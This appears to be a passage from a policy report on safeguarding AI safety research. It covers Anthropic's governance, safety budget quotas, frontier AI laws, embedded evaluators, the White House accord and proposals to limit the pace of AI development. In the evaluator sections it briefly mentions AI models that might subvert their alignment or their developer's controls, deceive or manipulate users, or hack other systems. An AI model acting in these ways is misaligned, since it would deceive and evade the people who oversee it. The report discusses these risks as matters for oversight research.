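Anthropic's listing gave ordinary investors very little formal power. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the general vote, no matter how many shares the company issues. Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus as warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". A hedge fund that thought Anthropic was wasting money on alignment research could not vote out the company's directors.

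The founders' special share protects their judgement from investors, but it does not protect safety if the founders themselves want to hurry a release. In that case, Amodei and his co-founders would still have to deal with the directors chosen by the Trust. If the group that holds the share has fewer than three founders for 90 days, the share disappears and the balance changes.

Investors without votes can still sell their shares. If the share price falls, raising money becomes more expensive and employees' shares lose value, which could turn staff against a costly delay. Anthropic is well protected from higher fundraising costs for now. Zinner reports that it kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale, compared with $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after 30 September. Investors' opinions will matter more if it has to raise money again.

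Anthropic's suppliers can also influence it through contracts. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company in shares without general voting rights, but suppliers also have contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner did not find the existence of these contracts alone to be evidence that a supplier had used them to apply pressure. Anthropic would still have to consider the payments before agreeing to a long pause.

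A stock market listing can also help outsiders hold a company to its purpose. Anthropic had to describe its structure in a document that carries legal liability for false statements. Listing makes it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit duty, too. Shareholders in an unlisted Delaware company must together own 2% of its shares to bring such a case, which for Anthropic would have cost more than $25 billion at the offer price. Once a company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Investors who want more caution could use this right, but so could those who want more profit, and courts usually defer to directors.

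There are few precedents for a listed public benefit corporation. ABC News names Warby Parker, Lemonade and Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

### Reserving money and staff

Companies can also fix the resources for safety in advance, so that researchers don't have to argue for them in every budget. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in *Science* that major technology companies and public funders devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. The proposal covered a wide range of work, including interpretability, honesty and tests for dangerous abilities. Applied to research compute, a third would be more than five times the share that Anthropic reported for safety in July 2026.

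Williams and Freund made a more modest suggestion, a minimum level of staffing or investment for Anthropic's safety goals. Anthropic already makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for seeing that the policy gets sufficient resources, but doesn't specify an amount. Williams and Freund also suggested requiring the board's approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability level.

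A company could promise safety research both a share of its budget and a minimum number of researchers, because the two protect against different problems. If a company must spend a third of its budget on safety, safety spending rises as the company grows but falls when it cuts costs. A minimum of 300 safety researchers still applies in a bad year, but becomes trivial if the company grows tenfold.

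A company making either promise has to define safety, the total used to calculate safety's share, and the period the promise covers. OpenAI's promise to Superalignment left the schedule open and excluded compute the company acquired later. A loose definition of safety makes evasion even easier. Suppose a company with a $10 billion research budget spends $600 million on alignment research and dangerous-capability tests, $1.6 billion on human feedback, and $1.2 billion on product filters and monitoring. By calling all of this safety, it can report $3.4 billion, or 34% of its budget, without starting any new projects.

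The company could also reclassify $4 billion of model training as product development, which would cut its research budget to $6 billion and the required third to $2 billion. Its spending on alignment research, dangerous-capability tests and human feedback together would then be enough to meet the requirement.

An auditor could catch both tricks by making the company recalculate earlier years under its new definitions. If the previous year's share also comes out at 34%, the company has relabelled its work without changing its priorities. The auditor would need payroll records as well as the compute logs and project descriptions that Dean and Larsen propose. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its safety policy about once a year, but that review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Auditors could add a spending check more easily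 than a judgement about the quality of research.

A large quota might waste money if a company had to fill it faster than it could hire good researchers. It also would not limit the rest of the budget, and in Gan's race model, companies respond to such a quota by doing more capability research.

A share reserved for safety research restrains a chief executive only if someone else must agree to cut it. If Anthropic wrote a minimum into its Responsible Scaling Policy today, the board could lower it after consulting the Trust, without needing the Trust's consent. Requiring consent from the Trust, or from the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, would make the minimum harder to cut when money was short.

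## What laws, outside audits, public funding and joint limits can do

A company's leaders can often loosen the protections they set up for its safety work. They have less control over laws, outside auditors, public grants and agreements with rivals. Some of these could make neglecting safety research expensive. Others only let more people see the neglect, which helps if customers, investors or officials then act on it.

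### What four sets of rules require

In the United States, the main rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 was the first, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show they comply.

| Rule | Dates | Developers it covers | What they must publish or report | Outside checks |
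|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with the fullest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | No audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, and critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No audit |
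| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Published in July 2025, with EU fines possible from August 2026 | Signatories whose general-purpose models could pose systemic risks | A safety framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluation of most such models, with exceptions |

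The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its October rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every seven minutes, so these fines alone would hardly affect its budget. Under the EU's AI Act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $81 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be about $2.4 billion.

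SB 53 also lets California fine a company for breaking its own safety framework. This gives legal force to promises that companies could previously break without legal penalty, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. If Anthropic had left its pause commitment in place, breaking it could have violated the law as well as embarrassed the company.

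None of the four requires a company to spend a set amount on safety research. The EU code comes closest, since its signatories agree to give the people who manage systemic risks appropriate staff, money and compute. The AI Office could question a company that gave its safety team too few resources, although the meaning of "appropriate" is open to dispute. SB 53 instead starts the planning process for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that outside researchers could use.

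The state laws therefore mostly make neglect visible, and only indirectly. Readers can learn from a framework which dangers a company says it tests for, and officials can learn from an incident report what went wrong, but neither document has to include how much compute the alignment team received. Lawmakers could fill that gap by requiring the kind of compute accounts that Dean and Larsen propose.

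### What outside evaluators can see

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many dangers depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. An evaluator has to be inside the company to check that.

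Anthropic and OpenAI both now have embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR began receiving employee-like access in October. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team has six people with nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analysis, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

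METR had already begun studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on compute, headcount, benchmark scores and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

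This access exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy imposes extra duties when the pace of progress doubles.

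In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without METR, outsiders would have had only the more reassuring public version. METR can't make Anthropic act on its finding, but the report prompted some calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

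OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the evaluators have published their terms:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
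| Length | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or OpenAI's controls | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
| Access | Parts of training, testing and internal deployment | A few models, including at least one internal one, with their raw reasoning and records of earlier tests |
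| Main limits | OpenAI sets the scope, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff not on an approved list | OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its evaluators' access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because outsiders can't study those models after a release. Transluce will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. Transluce will also report publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

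Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Staff conversations could reveal that managers had cut a test short or dismissed a warning, which a model's scores would not show. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilots and the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge.

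### Who pays evaluators and who can remove them

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover the compute and provide equipment and office space. Other testers receive fees. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer wrote that it sometimes paid private consultants but never made the payment depend on what they found.

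An unpaid evaluator may still want to keep its access to a developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor after a critical report, but Anthropic could end METR's access. Doing so would attract suspicion, which gives METR some protection as long as the public is paying attention.

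Critics also worry about personal ties. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR's spokesperson responded that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. METR also says it takes no funding from frontier developers. People in the field point out that it has always been small, and that former employees of these companies are often the best qualified to evaluate their models.

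*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) focuses more on funding and employment ties than on individuals. Wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining the same arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry. The comparison shows why the public might distrust an evaluator, but it doesn't show that any evaluator changed a finding. METR has publicly reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and it disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which is some evidence against that suspicion.

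The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has tried to set standards in an open letter with more than 100 signatories. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, and for frontier developers not to own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings. Accenture, which Anthropic has also appointed as an evaluator, might not meet the condition on other business, because it helps companies adopt Anthropic's models.

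*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found several gaps in AEF-1, the forum's more detailed standard. Its employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. It also allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Stricter disclosure would close these gaps, but it would not remove an evaluator's hope of future access. Removing that would require either a fixed term that the company could not cut short or a regulator that assigned evaluators and collected the fees.

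Private auditors are also trying to professionalise. AVERI, an auditing institute Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leaving OpenAI, proposed four levels of assurance for audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such levels could stop a company from presenting a brief test of one model as a full inspection.

Government evaluators don't rely on companies for their salaries, but they face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked officials at the US testing centre, now renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. If they do, an administration that wants faster development would hear about unfavourable results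 before the public and might try to soften them.

### Public money for neglected research

Public grants do little to change a company's incentives. They pay someone else to do research that the company has little reason to fund.

The UK AI Security Institute launched one of the largest such funds, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, about $36 million, and chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some researchers also receive compute. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a separate £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which aims to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and private donors put $20 million into research on safe machine learning.

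These sums are large for a university department but small for a frontier developer. Anthropic expects its computing commitments to average more than $100 billion a year through 2030, which equals the Alignment Project's entire budget about every three hours. If half of that compute went to research, and safety kept the 6% share of research compute that Anthropic reported for one week in July, Anthropic would spend about $3 billion a year on compute for safety. That is more than 80 times the Alignment Project's budget, so even a small change in one company's priorities could outweigh the grants.

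A levy on developers could reduce the difference. Charging Anthropic and OpenAI 0.1% of their run-rate revenue, $81 billion and $50 billion respectively, would raise $131 million a year. The levy would not give either company a reason to do more safety research itself, and a company might cut its own work on topics the levy already funded. But it would protect some research from a bad quarter or a new chief executive.

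Outside researchers can study questions that might embarrass a company and publish the answers without its approval. This is harder when the question requires chat logs, an unreleased model or thousands of chips. Public funds also accept company money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it. The institute can limit their influence by choosing the projects itself, but it would still have less to spend if OpenAI withdrew.

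### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies developing frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

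1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company responds.

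The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories had already adopted several of the accord's practices. Companies don't have to publish the audits, so a board committee might see neglect that stays hidden from everyone else.

Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from getting ahead. A law requiring the four layers would still let each company choose its own speed. The audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, although companies in his model respond to safer technology by racing faster. In the model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept their old pace. Because they speed up, it falls only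 to 66%.

Supporters of the accord think the companies should take responsibility for safety themselves. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and that any company alarmed by its own models is free to slow them down. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Huang argued that companies earn trust through safety. A voluntary agreement can also take effect immediately and change as the technology does. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

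The defence is strongest where companies already benefit from a control. Every developer has reason to stop its models from hacking strangers, and shared standards could help each avoid repeating the others' mistakes. The defence is weaker for research that makes one company lose a lead but protects everybody. Henry Papadatos, who directs SaferAI, told Curi that voluntary disclosures depend on the companies' goodwill, which he did not consider sufficient.

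The accord has since gained some force. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's SI Force told developers to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Officials may be able to enforce this request informally because the companies want government contracts and permission to release their models. OpenAI also presented its four pilots as fulfilling the accord, so the accord may already have encouraged some access, though less than Altman had promised.

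### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Two months before the accord, employees of frontier developers asked for something closer to a common rule in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development.

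The letter asks for the ability to impose a pause or speed limit later, but doesn't call for either now. This is a more modest request than the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter called for, and it came from people inside the industry. Signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. One version listed 1,171 employees, and Willison later recorded 1,324.

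Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the letter as companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI was more cautious in its own statement, saying that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world will need to control its pace (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

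Zuckerberg opposed the letter on the day it attracted wide attention, although his chief scientist had signed it. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that he considered predictions of AI doom and centralised control more dangerous. Other critics suspected that leading companies wanted to change the rules in their favour. OpenAI's part in drafting the letter makes that suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't explain why more than a thousand employees, many with valuable shares, would ask for limits on their industry.

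The US government was already affecting the pace in a less orderly way. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These interventions show that the government can slow a release, but they restricted particular models and did not stop the companies from using AI to build the next ones.

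By early December, the letter had changed the debate more than the rules. The companies' leaders endorsed slower development in September, but the accord that followed did not address its pace. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, and OpenAI published data that could help companies compare their progress. Both steps were voluntary, and neither created the international tools that the signatories had requested.

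### Verification, competition law and foreign rivals

A limit on how fast AI advances requires a way to measure that speed, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that this is hard even with unusual access. METR's main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. If a common rule had capped progress at 1.5 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have broken it by some of these methods and complied by others.

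A limit on research compute would be easier to verify than a limit on progress, because inspectors can count chips and computing hours. But it would miss gains from better algorithms, and a company could relabel capability research as safety work or product development. Companies would also have a reason to cheat. Gan points out that if every company slows equally, their relative positions stay the same, so a company that secretly speeds up still improves its odds of winning.

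Competition law creates a different problem, because rivals who agree to delay better products may look like a cartel, even if they are sincerely worried about safety. Gan notes that the accord's regular meetings to set standards could raise such concerns. US Justice Department guidance leaves room for some cooperation, because officials judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan thinks the law could treat safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Companies would face less legal risk if a government set the limit, which may be one reason they keep asking governments to do so.

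An American limit would not bind Chinese developers. If American companies were six months ahead and a rule halved their speed, Chinese companies still working at the old speed would catch up in 12 months. Safety researchers could use that year, but the United States would lose its lead unless the two countries reached an agreement before then. The prospects for an agreement are mixed. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic". A few days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw a chance for safety talks with Beijing, and Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies could review each other's models.

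Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, both countries could prefer restraint once they considered the danger high enough, but at intermediate levels of danger each would need to verify that the other was complying with their agreement. Neither government is likely to welcome foreign inspectors into its most advanced data centres, and either could have secret military projects that an agreement between companies would not cover.
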